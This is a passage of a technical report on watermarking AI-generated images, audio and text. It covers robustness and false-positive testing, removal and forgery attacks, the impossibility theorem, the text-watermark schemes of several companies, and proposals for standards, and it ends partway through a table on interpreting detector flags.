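Visibility is the hardest of the three to measure. Gowal and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in single pictures, without the original for comparison, and collected 10,000 ratings for each watermark. Automatic measures had missed some obvious flaws, especially small ones. Logos, pencil sketches and pictures with large areas of one colour are the hardest to mark invisibly, and a company may decide to leave nearly blank pictures unmarked. A standard should therefore require human raters and include such pictures in the test.

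### Who uses what in 2026

SynthID is becoming the industry's most widely shared watermark. By October 2025, Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. A year later, the company's count was over 180 billion pieces of content, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which names OpenAI and Nvidia as partners. On October 7, 2026, Google opened its detector as a public platform for content from its own and its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* that the detector will "soon" cover Apple's models too.

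OpenAI adopted SynthID on May 19, 2026, for images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and continued to add C2PA's Content Credentials, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company extended SynthID to audio on July 31.

The public tool for checking OpenAI's content checks images for both signals but audio only for SynthID, according to OpenAI's *Content provenance*. The EU's transparency code asks signatories for two layers in audio as well, but the public can check only one of them with this tool.

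With a shared watermark, a newsroom doesn't have to run a dozen detectors. But sharing makes SynthID a more valuable target, because a method that removes it would work on the output of several of the largest AI companies.

### How to specify a robustness test

A claim that a watermark survives cropping means little unless readers know how much of the picture is left. In a complete test, testers specify the changes made to the files, the strength of each change, the number and kind of files, and the permitted false-positive rate. They then report the detection rate after each change.

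*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) simulates a screenshot by shrinking the picture to 75% of its size, compressing it at JPEG quality 70 and enlarging it again. Another laboratory could repeat these steps exactly, which would be difficult with real screenshots from different phones.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version for Google's partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of change. They chose a threshold that gave an average false-positive rate of 0.1% across the most severe changes, and used it throughout. Using a single threshold is a good rule because a detector in use can't adjust its threshold to an unknown change. With changes of random strength, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marks. The table compares its detection rates at the greatest strength with those of two open watermarks.

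| Kind of change | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Text or logo on top | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Spatial, such as cropping and rotation | 99.97% | 76% | 15% |
| Several changes together | 98.1% | 56% | 27% |
| All | 99.7% | 83% | 67% |

SynthID-O's figures are excellent, but its developers chose which changes to test and presumably trained it to withstand them. Independent laboratories have mostly tested open watermarks, because they can run those themselves. Kazempourradi and colleagues report the following results.

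| Files | Change and strength | False positives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 pictures | JPEG, quality 75 | One in a million, calculated | Detected: PixelSeal 100%, TrustMark-Q 100%, WAM 98%, the older DWT-DCT 1% |
| 85 pictures | Crop to half the width and height | No detection rate given | Bits read correctly: WAM 96%, PixelSeal 83%, TrustMark-Q 51%, Video Seal 50% |
| 46 sound clips | MP3, 128 kilobits per second | None in 46 unmarked clips | AudioSeal's full payload correct in 98% of copies |
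| 6 video clips | H.264, CRF 23 (ordinary compression) | One in a million, calculated | Video Seal detected in all 6 |

Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right, so the crop destroyed the TrustMark-Q and Video Seal marks. Six video clips are too few to support any general claim. The audio test was also slightly easier than real use, because the software lined up each compressed clip with the original before decoding it, and someone who has only the received file can't do that.

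*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev et al., 2026) is the largest comparison, testing 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of change or attack at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. No method resisted everything. Most modern marks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, but many failed when the picture was rotated slightly, because rotation moves the pattern out of the positions the decoder checks. Some methods add a second signal that the decoder uses to realign the picture.

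#### Sound that has been rebuilt

Neural codecs reduce speech to a compact description and rebuild the sound from it. The rebuilt voice sounds nearly the same, but the watermark's faint signal may be lost. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) point out in *CRAW* that audio watermarks added after generation fail under such codecs and under noise-removal software, both of which are in routine use. A watermark could therefore do very well in the MP3 test and still disappear on an ordinary call.

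Developers can train watermarks to withstand codecs. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that training with two recent codecs, Mimi and SNAC, also made a watermark more robust to codecs that were not used in training. A standard should require testing with at least one codec that the developer did not know about in advance, and should change that codec regularly.

The lack of re-recording tests is a more serious gap. Kazempourradi and colleagues' ten audio changes do not include playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it on a phone, and their image changes do not include photographing a screen. People often do both. A standard could specify the loudspeaker, microphone, distance and background noise, though such tests cost more than those run entirely in software.

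#### Checking the false-positive rate

False-positive rates are often higher than developers advertise. For example, *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) used 100 unmarked pictures to set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate. On 500 new pictures, five of the seven watermarks had rates between 1.7% and 3.4%. A sample of 100 pictures is too small to locate a threshold that only one in 100 should pass.

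The false positive rate also depends on the kind of picture and on the secret key that determines the watermark's pattern. Developers often calculate the rate as an average over all possible keys, but a company may use one key for everything. If nine keys in ten never cause a false positive and the tenth causes them in 10% of files, the average rate is 1%, but a company using the tenth key has a rate of 10%. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Stable Signature's rate on screenshots of web pages could exceed 40% with an unlucky key, compared with an advertised 1%.

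The decision rule can also cause errors. TrustMark's own detector falsely detected a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant, because it accepts any payload that its error correction can decode. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the expected payload instead.

A standard should therefore require a test with the company's actual key and decision rule, and a separate false positive rate for each kind of content. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a laboratory must test 3,688 independent unmarked pictures without a single false positive.

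### Deliberate removal

Ordinary edits damage watermarks by accident, but attackers can look for the most damaging method. Abud and colleagues found that purpose-built removal tools damaged watermarks most for a given loss of image quality. Regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the image, was among the most destructive attacks. It replaces the pixels that hold the watermark, so it badly damaged watermarks added after generation, and only some of those built in during generation survived reliably.

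Adding a second watermark can also erase the first. Different watermarks mostly coexisted, but applying the same one again usually erased the original. Watermarks with a secret key could survive if the second application used a different key. A company that gives everyone its encoder may therefore also be giving them a way to remove its watermark.

*MarkNull* (2026) reports a test of attacks meant to remove SynthID from 20 pictures made by Google's Imagen 3, with Gemini as the detector. The watermark withstood one attack but failed badly against the advanced ones. The sample is small, so even an attack that worked on all 20 pictures could have a true success rate as low as 86%. Still, the test is a useful correction to the 99.98% figure, which covers ordinary edits. Gowal and colleagues themselves consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive on a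 large scale.

Public challenges can test watermarks against attackers whom the developer didn't choose. The NeurIPS 2024 contest "Erasing the Invisible" gave entrants 300 watermarked images in each of two tracks. Entrants knew the watermarking method but not its settings in one track, and neither in the other. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), the organisers measured how many watermarks a detector still found at a 0.1% false-positive rate and scored the quality of the images. The quality score is essential because anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the image. A standard could adopt this format almost unchanged.

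### Forgery

A forger puts a valid-looking mark on content that the named company's system did not make. A politician could use this to discredit a genuine photograph, since a public detector would then report that AI made it. Forgery may be more harmful than removal because people are likely to believe a positive result, while a missing mark proves little.

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) distinguishes forgery attacks that transfer a mark to an existing picture from those that generate a new picture with the same mark. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) presents a forgery attack that needs only one marked picture and no access to the detector.

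One defence against forgery is to use several keys. The company picks one at random for each picture, and its detector rejects any picture that seems to carry more than one. A forger who learns the pattern from many marked pictures tends to blend the keys. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025), an attack on the Tree-Ring watermark succeeded every time against one key but 2% of the time against four. With five example pictures, the forger succeeded 45% of the time, though the forgeries were of poor quality. This was a preliminary test against one attack. The defence may be less effective against a forger who copies the mark from a single picture, because that picture carries only one key.

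Gowal and colleagues suggest a second defence, in which the company stores a fingerprint of each picture it generates and accepts a mark as genuine only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. This should stop most forgeries of unrelated photographs, but the company has to keep a record of everything its users generate.

### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, even better training cannot produce a strong watermark. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality. A weak watermark only has to resist a specified list of changes.

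The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality. Given a prompt x and an output y, the attacker can find the output's quality score Q(x, y), which is between 0 and 1. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes to an output that have a reasonable chance of preserving its quality. A long enough series of these changes must also be able to lead from any good output to any other.

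The attack makes a small random change, keeps it only if the quality has not fallen, and repeats. The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

To see why this defeats any mark, suppose that a million different pictures would answer a prompt equally well, and that the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Only about 1,000 of the million can then count as marked, since otherwise the detector would flag too many pictures that have nothing to do with the company. The generator delivers one of those 1,000, and each random change moves the attacker to a neighbouring picture among the million. After enough changes, the attacker is equally likely to have any of the million, just as enough shuffling removes a pack's original order. The chance that the final picture is marked is therefore 0.1%. In general, with a false-positive rate of α, the attack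 succeeds with a probability close to 1 − α.

A better-designed pattern can't help, because the argument depends only on how few good outputs are marked. A company could mark a larger share, but this would produce more false positives.

A watermark depends on having several good outputs to choose from. If a prompt has only one correct answer, the attack's random changes can't produce another good one, but the company can't watermark the answer either. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because better models can judge quality more accurately. In their experiments, the attack removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks with only minor loss of quality.

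#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not give the amount of work needed to remove a particular watermark. That varies with the number of changes needed before the result no longer depends on the starting picture, which nobody knows how to calculate for real pictures. If an attacker needs 1,000 successful changes and one attempt in five preserves quality, each picture takes about 5,000 attempts, each followed by a quality check. That might well be worthwhile for someone with one fake photograph, but probably not for a spammer with a million pictures.

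It also has little bearing on ordinary users, who crop, compress and share pictures without trying to remove a watermark. Even a weak watermark is enough to identify their copies, and a robustness test with a fixed list of changes measures whether the watermark survives this kind of editing.

The attack preserves quality but not content, so the attacker may start with one picture of a flood and end with a different one that is just as good. That is enough for someone who wants any convincing picture of a flood. But an attacker who needs to show a certain minister standing in a certain street has to reject every change that alters the face or the place, which leaves fewer pictures to move between. The proof may then not apply, though regeneration might still work.

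*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tested the theorem's assumptions on text. An AI judge approved every change, but human reviewers found that about 60% of the texts that had lost their watermarks had also lost quality. An apparent success rate of 50% would therefore mean a real rate of about 20%. This shows that the attack was much less practical in 2025 than the proof might suggest. It does not refute the theorem, because the judge failed to meet the first assumption. The evidence covers only text, with up to 20 reviewed examples for each combination of watermark and attack. A better judge would make the attack stronger.

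For images, the theorem is mainly a reason not to write "impossible to remove" into a standard. Attackers already have methods that need less computation than a long random walk.

### What a standard can fix

Kazempourradi and colleagues note that C2PA, like the EU, sets no performance threshold for watermarks. A standards body could set one for ordinary edits now, specifying the edits and their strengths, the number and kinds of test files, the maximum false-positive rate and the minimum detection rate. Deliberate attacks need a separate, regularly revised test, because new tools may defeat a watermark that passed earlier.

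It could also standardise the payload without choosing a watermark. C2PA's register listed 44 watermarking methods in September 2026, and the open ones that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested carry between 0 and 1,024 bits. A common format could reserve bits for the version, the company, the address of a provenance record and error correction. The version is important because pictures already in circulation keep their old watermarks when a company replaces its decoder. The number of bits also limits how many files can have their own identifier. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 identifiers, and when Kazempourradi and colleagues assigned these at random to 200 files, two files received the same one.

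The standard should also cover smaller technical details. The same decoder read some bits differently on two types of processor because the software converted colours in slightly different ways. In another test, adding a watermark changed 62% of pictures so much that their ISCC, a common type of fingerprint, no longer matched that of the original. A company that uses both should therefore calculate the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

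The hardest choice is whether to publish the detector. If anyone can run it, journalists can check pictures without asking the developer, and independent laboratories can measure its errors on screenshots, drawings and other content the developer neglected. But an attacker can also use it to test altered copies until it misses the watermark in one, or to check whether a forgery works. Publishing the decoder network itself is riskier, because an attacker can then calculate which pixels to change instead of guessing. Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy in that case.

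Keeping the detector secret does not make a watermark permanent, because the attack in the theorem does not use the detector. Secrecy does slow many easier attacks, which helps when the aim is to make removal harder. A reasonable compromise is to let the public submit files to an online service that limits the number of queries, and to give the detector only to accredited laboratories, which would publish the error rates they find.

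## Watermarks in text

A photograph has millions of pixels that can each change slightly without anyone noticing, but a 300-word answer has only about 400 tokens, and changing one can change the meaning. Most AI companies therefore add a text watermark while the model is writing, when it often has several good words to choose from. This watermark is the only layer the EU's transparency code requires for plain text.

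At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The soup was very", the model might give "hot" 50%, "good" 30% and "salty" 20%. A watermark uses a secret key to influence this random choice. The effect on one word isn't enough to identify a watermark, but a detector with the key can add up the effects over hundreds of words.

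### Counting the favoured tokens

In 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that is easy to analyse. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It combines the secret key with the preceding token to start a random-number generator. The same key and token always produce the same numbers.
2. It uses those numbers to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens, called green, and the rest, called red. The green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary.
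3. It adds a fixed amount δ to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the token's probability by e^δ, after which the software rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks a token at random from the new probabilities.

Suppose the green tokens start with half of the probability. A δ of 0.405 multiplies their probabilities by 1.5, and after all the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, the green tokens' combined share is 60%. The software can still pick a red token, so the model can write any sentence it could have written without the watermark.

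The detector doesn't need the model. It repeats the first two steps for each token in the text and counts how many are green. In a text written without the key, each token has a chance γ of being green. If the T tokens are independent, the count g has an average of γT and a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector's score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that average:

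z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For a reasonably long text without the watermark, z follows the bell curve, and only 1% of such texts score above 2.33. A detector with that threshold has a false-positive rate of 1%.

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the watermark raises the green rate to 60%, the average marked text has 120, which gives a z of 20/7.07, or 2.83. At 400 tokens, the average marked text has 240 green tokens, compared with 200 in unmarked text, and z is 4.0. Doubling the length multiplies z by only about 1.4 because the standard deviation also grows.

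Marked texts of 200 tokens have an average z of 2.83, but many score lower. A text of that length needs at least 117 green tokens to exceed the threshold of 2.33, and about 69% of marked texts have that many. At 400 tokens, the detection rate is about 95%. A stricter false-positive rate of 0.1% raises the threshold to 3.09, and the average marked text then needs 239 tokens to reach it instead of 136.

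The formula also assumes that every token is new evidence. A song that repeats its chorus ten times breaks this assumption. The same tokens follow each other every time, so if the chorus happens to contain many green tokens, they are counted ten times. A detector should count each repeated sequence only once.

### How edits weaken the signal

Suppose someone replaces a quarter of the tokens in the 200-token text without knowing which are green. On average, half of the 50 new tokens are green, as are 60% of the remaining 150. The expected count falls from 120 to 115, and z falls to 2.12, just below the threshold.

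This calculation holds only if the replaced tokens are the only ones that lose their marks. But if a token's colour depends on the four tokens before it, the detector can recover the colour only when all five are unchanged. With random replacements, the chance of this is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The z-score falls to about 0.7, which is hard to tell from the score of an unmarked text.

| What determines a token's colour | Marks that survive | Average z, 200 tokens | Detection rate |
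|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, for comparison | 100% | 2.83 | 69% |
| The key alone | 75% | 2.12 | 41% |
| The key and one preceding token | 56% | 1.59 | 23% |
| The key and four preceding tokens | 24% | 0.67 | 5% |

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) uses one fixed grouping of the vocabulary, which makes the watermark more robust. But anyone who collects enough marked text can work out much of the grouping by counting which words are unusually common. They could then remove or forge the watermark. If the grouping instead depends on the four preceding tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 gives 10²⁰ possible contexts, far too many to learn by counting.

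The position of the edits also affects the result. Rewriting one continuous passage of 50 tokens destroys only the marks on those tokens and the next four, so even the most fragile scheme in the table keeps a z of about 2.06. Swapping every fourth word does far more damage because it leaves no run of five unchanged tokens. A robustness test therefore has to specify both the number and the position of the edits.

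For the same reason, someone can easily change what a marked text means without removing the watermark. Adding a single "not" to the 200-token text disturbs at most five marks, so z hardly falls, and the detector still links the company's model to a claim the model never made.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. Instead of favouring part of the vocabulary, it holds a knockout tournament between possible next tokens. With two rounds, the method works as follows:

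1. The software draws four candidates from the model's own probabilities. The same token can appear more than once, so the draw might be "hot", "good", "hot" and "salty".
2. The key and the preceding tokens assign each token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round.
3. In the first round, the candidates meet in pairs and the one with the higher number wins. Chance decides ties. If "hot" has a 0 and the others have a 1, "good" and "salty" go through.
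4. In the second round, the winners meet again with new numbers. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

Each additional round doubles the number of candidates required. To check a text, the detector recalculates the numbers for its tokens. They average 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because tokens with a 1 tend to win.

The software doesn't have to hold the tournament. If p is a token's probability, b is its number for the round (0 or 1) and G is the total probability of all tokens with a 1, then the token's probability after one round is

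p × (1 + b − G)

In the example, G is 0.5, so "hot" falls from 50% to 25%, "good" rises from 30% to 45%, and "salty" rises from 20% to 30%. Google offers this form of SynthID-Text as open-source software. It is a "logits processor", which adjusts the model's scores before the model picks a token.

The bias in the example, which looks as large as the green list's, averages out over all possible keys because every candidate is equally likely to get a 1. A different key might have given "hot" a 1 and the other two a 0, which would have raised "hot" to 75% and lowered "good" to 15% and "salty" to 10%. Averaging this case with the example gives 50% for "hot", 30% for "good" and 20% for "salty", which are the model's original probabilities.

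### Keeping the model's probabilities

*TTMark* (2026) defines a watermark as distortion-free if the probabilities, averaged over all possible keys, are exactly those of the unmarked model. The tournament meets this definition, but the green list does not, because it always adds probability to the favoured tokens.

The purest distortion-free schemes replace the random choice with numbers that look random but come from the key. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, compares this to generating coin flips from a secret number. Someone who knows the number can reproduce the flips, which look fair to everyone else. An ordinary coin has a one in 4,096 chance of matching 12 of them in a row.

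The software gives each candidate token a number u between 0 and 1, calculated from the key and the preceding tokens. It then picks the token with the highest value of u^(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. Suppose "hot", "good" and "salty" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If their values of u are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, the results are 0.36, 0.70 and 0.002, and the software picks "good". Over many keys, it picks each token with exactly probability p. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high values of u.

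The drawback of this method is repetition. The key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so a user who asks the same question 20 times gets the same answer 20 times. This doesn't matter to someone who wants one good answer, but the method would be useless for someone who wants 20 different café names.

OpenAI's textGrain limits how much entropy, or remaining uncertainty, the watermark can remove from the model's choices. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, gives an example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), an interview on the Chinese science news site 科学网. The model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average stays at 50%. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the watermark removes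 12% of the entropy. The u^(1/p) method removes all of it. A higher limit makes the watermark easier to detect but the answers less varied.

Mistral's method instead keeps several sets of keys, called keyrings, and secretly picks one for each request, so the same question can get different answers. But the detector has no information about which keyring the software used, so it has to try them all, and each attempt adds another chance of a false positive. With 64 keyrings and a threshold that gives each a 1% false positive rate, about 47% of unmarked texts would trigger at least one. The detector therefore needs a much stricter threshold for each keyring.

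Mistral reports that its method detected 91–95% of marked 256-token passages at a false-positive target of 0.1%, a higher rate than SynthID-Text, textGrain and the watermark from *TextSeal2* (2026) achieved with a similar loss of variety. OpenAI, however, reports that its own method, textGrain, matched or beat the others it tested, including SynthID-Text. Each company ran its own comparison. Mistral's claim is easier to assess because Mistral gives the passage length, the false-positive target and the loss of variety.

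### Why mathematics, code and short answers carry little signal

A text watermark can only be embedded where the model has more than one plausible next word. After "2 + 2 =", the model will almost certainly write "4", regardless of the watermarking key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the only correct word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica".

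The green-list scheme shows how quickly the signal disappears. With γ = 0.5 and the same δ as before, the table gives the expected share of green tokens for four kinds of choice. For each kind, it also gives the length at which the average marked text would reach z = 2.33 if every choice were of that kind.

| Choice at each step | Green tokens | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Many equally likely tokens | 60% | 136 tokens |
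| Two equally likely tokens | 55% | 543 tokens |
| One token at 99%, another at 1% | 50.2% | About 320,000 tokens |
| Only one possible token | 50% | No length is enough |

Two equally likely tokens give only half of the usual signal, because half the time both are the same colour and the key doesn't affect the choice between them. The tournament's signal also weakens when there is less choice between tokens. In its first round, the average winning number is ½ + (1 − Σp²)/4, where Σp² is the chance that two draws produce the same token. This average is 0.655 for the soup example and 0.505 for a 99–1 choice.

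Code gives a model less freedom in choosing tokens than prose does, but more than arithmetic. A wrong command breaks a program, while a comment can be worded in many ways, so Anthropic expects most of the watermark in code to be in places like comments. Short answers have too few tokens for reliable detection, even if every choice is open. The EU's code of practice requires no watermark on texts under 200 tokens, which is sensible because the simple scheme misses about three in ten watermarked texts even at that length.

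Better detectors can recover some of the lost signal. Suppose a 400-token solution to a mathematics problem has 100 open choices with a green rate of 60%, and 300 forced ones. Counting all 400 tokens gives an average z of 1.0. Counting only the 100 open choices gives 2.0, because the forced tokens add noise but no signal. Mistral's detector applies this idea by weighting tokens according to how probable they were. Such a detector has to estimate the probabilities, typically by running a language model over the text, so each check takes more computation.

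*TTMark* instead marks pairs of tokens. A token with no real alternative may be followed by one with several, so a scheme that considers both together has more options. The paper reports better detection in text with few choices, but no scheme can mark a text that has only one correct wording.

### textGrain in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it released one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had debated the project for two years and that the watermark had been ready for about a year. OpenAI introduced a text watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026, in response to the AI Act. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

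OpenAI's watermark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products can switch it on for selected models anywhere in the world. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, which reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark but not who wrote the prompt. OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open-source software.

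The published results use a false-positive target of 1%. The psychology figures come from Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026), and the synonym figures come from 科学网.

| Passages | Length | Change | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 200 tokens | None | About 80% |
| Psychology | 400 tokens | None | About 95% |
| Synonym test | 400 tokens | None | 92% |
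| Synonym test | 400 tokens | 10% of words replaced | 66% |
| Synonym test | 400 tokens | 25% of words replaced | 17% |

Watermarks are easier to detect in text about psychology because the subject leaves many ways to phrase a point. OpenAI found detection rates "substantially lower" in mathematics. The 95% detection rate is therefore close to the best case, and a teacher checking a set of physics solutions should expect a far lower one. The 1% false-positive rate is a target rather than a measured rate, and several image watermarks have missed such targets on new pictures.

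The drop to 17% is much steeper than it would be if only the replaced words lost their marks. If only those marks were lost in the simple scheme, replacing a quarter of 400 tokens would still leave a detection rate of about 75%. A calculation with the same bell curve suggests that textGrain loses marks as if each depended on about three tokens, which fits Li's description of the key working together with the preceding context. This estimate is rough because a word can be more than one token and OpenAI's detector may weight tokens differently.

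Replacing a quarter of the words by hand takes patience, but any chatbot can do it in seconds. Li expects textGrain to be useful mainly against people who copy and paste AI text without changing it. There are probably many such people, so textGrain still has some value for a publisher or a school.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as "a version of the SynthID-Text approach", which settles conflicting press reports about whether it uses Google's method. But Anthropic has its own key, so Google's detector can't recognise Claude's text, and Anthropic's can't recognise Gemini's.

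Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026 for new models and has since added it to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support it, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the key has no random choice to influence.

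Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. This gives better coverage, since text crosses borders easily. For example, a ChatGPT answer generated in New York with the default settings has no watermark, even if a newspaper in Paris publishes it.

The watermark also covers more than the law requires. The AI Act exempts standard editing such as grammar correction, but the software marks both edits and original drafts because it can't distinguish them. The watermark is barely detectable in an edit. If Claude corrects 12 tokens in a 400-token essay, the simple scheme gives an average z of 0.12. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) points out that the mark is therefore weakest in the case that the law exempts.

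Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and other eligible groups. In August, The Next Web noted that the company had published no figures for false positives or missed detections, and Anthropic's support page still had none in December. OpenAI's results are discouraging, but they let people judge how much weight to give a detection result.

### Translation and rewriting

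Translation can add a watermark or remove one. If a novelist asks Claude to translate a chapter she wrote, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text carries the watermark. If she instead takes a chapter Claude wrote and runs it through a translation program that doesn't add a watermark, the program replaces all the original tokens and the watermark is lost. A detector can therefore flag a text that a person originally wrote and miss one that an AI wrote.

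Rewriting by another model has the same effect as translation. Someone who pastes Claude's text into ChatGPT for rewriting will probably remove Claude's mark, but in the EU the new version may carry OpenAI's. A check would still show that AI was involved, though not which model wrote the first draft. Someone who rewrites the text with an open-weight model that has no watermark leaves no mark.

The impossibility theorem for strong watermarks also applies to text, but rewriting text is so easy that most people who want to remove a watermark don't need the attack used in the theorem's proof. Li suggests research into watermarks based on meaning and the structure of an argument, which could survive a change of wording. They would be harder to build, because a model has much less freedom to vary its meaning than its wording.

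### The dispute over quality

The technology writer John Gruber objected when Anthropic announced its watermark. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes him as calling it unacceptable for a tool to "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to hide clues about a text's origin. Others replied that watermarking doesn't affect quality, or asked how anyone would measure it.

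Part of the dispute is about why models choose words at random. They do so because it improves their writing, as Gruber (2026) accepts in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*. Always choosing the most likely word makes text too predictable, and the model can get stuck. If there were always one best word, any watermark that sometimes chose another would make the text worse. A distortion-free watermark only changes where the random numbers come from, so for a single answer it should make the text no worse on average.

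The evidence mostly supports the claim that watermarking doesn't reduce the quality of text. In a test of roughly 20 million responses, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in user ratings. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral also report no meaningful loss of quality in their own tests. All four companies have a commercial interest in this result, but Google's test was large. If users rated 1% of the answers, and half of the rated answers were watermarked, the test could have detected a change of about half a percentage point in the share of positive ratings.

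No test can show that a watermark meets Gruber's standard of not "an iota", because a finding of no significant difference can't rule out a small one. Ratings of single answers also can't detect the loss of variety between answers, which is the main drawback of distortion-free schemes. His objection is stronger against green lists, which do change the model's probabilities. In the example with a δ of 0.405, a red word with a probability of 50% falls to 40% if all the alternatives are green. That might well be a real loss for a poet choosing between two words, even if most readers of a business email would never notice.

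A standard could settle part of the dispute by requiring companies to test for both kinds of drawback and report the results. One test would compare the quality of single answers with and without the watermark, and the other would give the model the same prompt many times and measure how much the answers vary.

### The European Commission's five criteria

A study for the European Commission (2026), from May 2026, assessed ways to mark and identify AI-generated text and found existing techniques "promising". It used five criteria:

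- **Effectiveness:** how well a technique distinguishes AI-generated from human text.
- **Robustness:** how mature the technique is and how well it withstands editing.
- **Reliability:** how consistently it works across subjects and purposes, and how hard the mark is to learn and forge.
- **Accessibility:** how easily people can check a text and correctly interpret the answer.
- **Interoperability:** how feasible it is to detect marks in one way for all companies and technologies.

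The study's terms differ slightly from those in the Commission's later guidelines on Article 50, which treat the ability to distinguish a system's output from other content as part of reliability, not effectiveness. A company could pass an effectiveness test under one definition and fail it under the other, so a standard should choose one set of definitions and specify a measurement for each.

Interoperability is currently the weakest aspect of text watermarks. Each company has its own key, so a newsroom checking an article for ten companies' marks needs access to ten detectors. If each has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a human-written article is almost 10%. A shared checking service could use stricter thresholds to reduce this to 1%, but it would then miss more marked texts.

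Different companies' watermarks can be compared even if the companies do not share a key or a method. A standard could require every company to test passages of 200 and 400 tokens in prose, mathematics and code, at the same measured false-positive rate. The laboratory would repeat the test after replacing 10% and 25% of the words at random, after translating the text into another language and back, and after a rewrite by a model the company had not seen before the test.

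## Running a detector and reading its answer

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a watermark detector and gets 890 flags. How many of those flags are correct depends on the detector's error rates and on how many of the essays are watermarked. The company that makes the detector can measure its error rates in a laboratory, but the share of watermarked essays depends on what the students did.

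### From a score to a flag

A detector calculates a score, such as the z-score for a green-list watermark, and reports a mark if the score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the company scores many texts it knows have no mark, such as essays written before AI watermarks existed. For a false-positive rate of 1%, it chooses the score that only 1% of those texts exceed. With that target, OpenAI's textGrain detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology.

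Suppose 10% of the university's essays carry a mark and the same rates apply. The detector flags 800 of the 1,000 marked essays and 90 of the 9,000 unmarked ones, so about 90% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of the essays carry a mark, it flags 80 of the 100 marked essays and 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones, so only about 45% of its flags are correct. The share falls because there are fewer marked essays to find, while the detector's error rates stay the same.

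With π for the share of marked texts, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Editing lowers d but leaves f unchanged. The table includes the 17% detection rate that OpenAI measured after replacing a quarter of the words in 400-token passages. The last row shows a stricter threshold, assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width.

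| Essays with a mark | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
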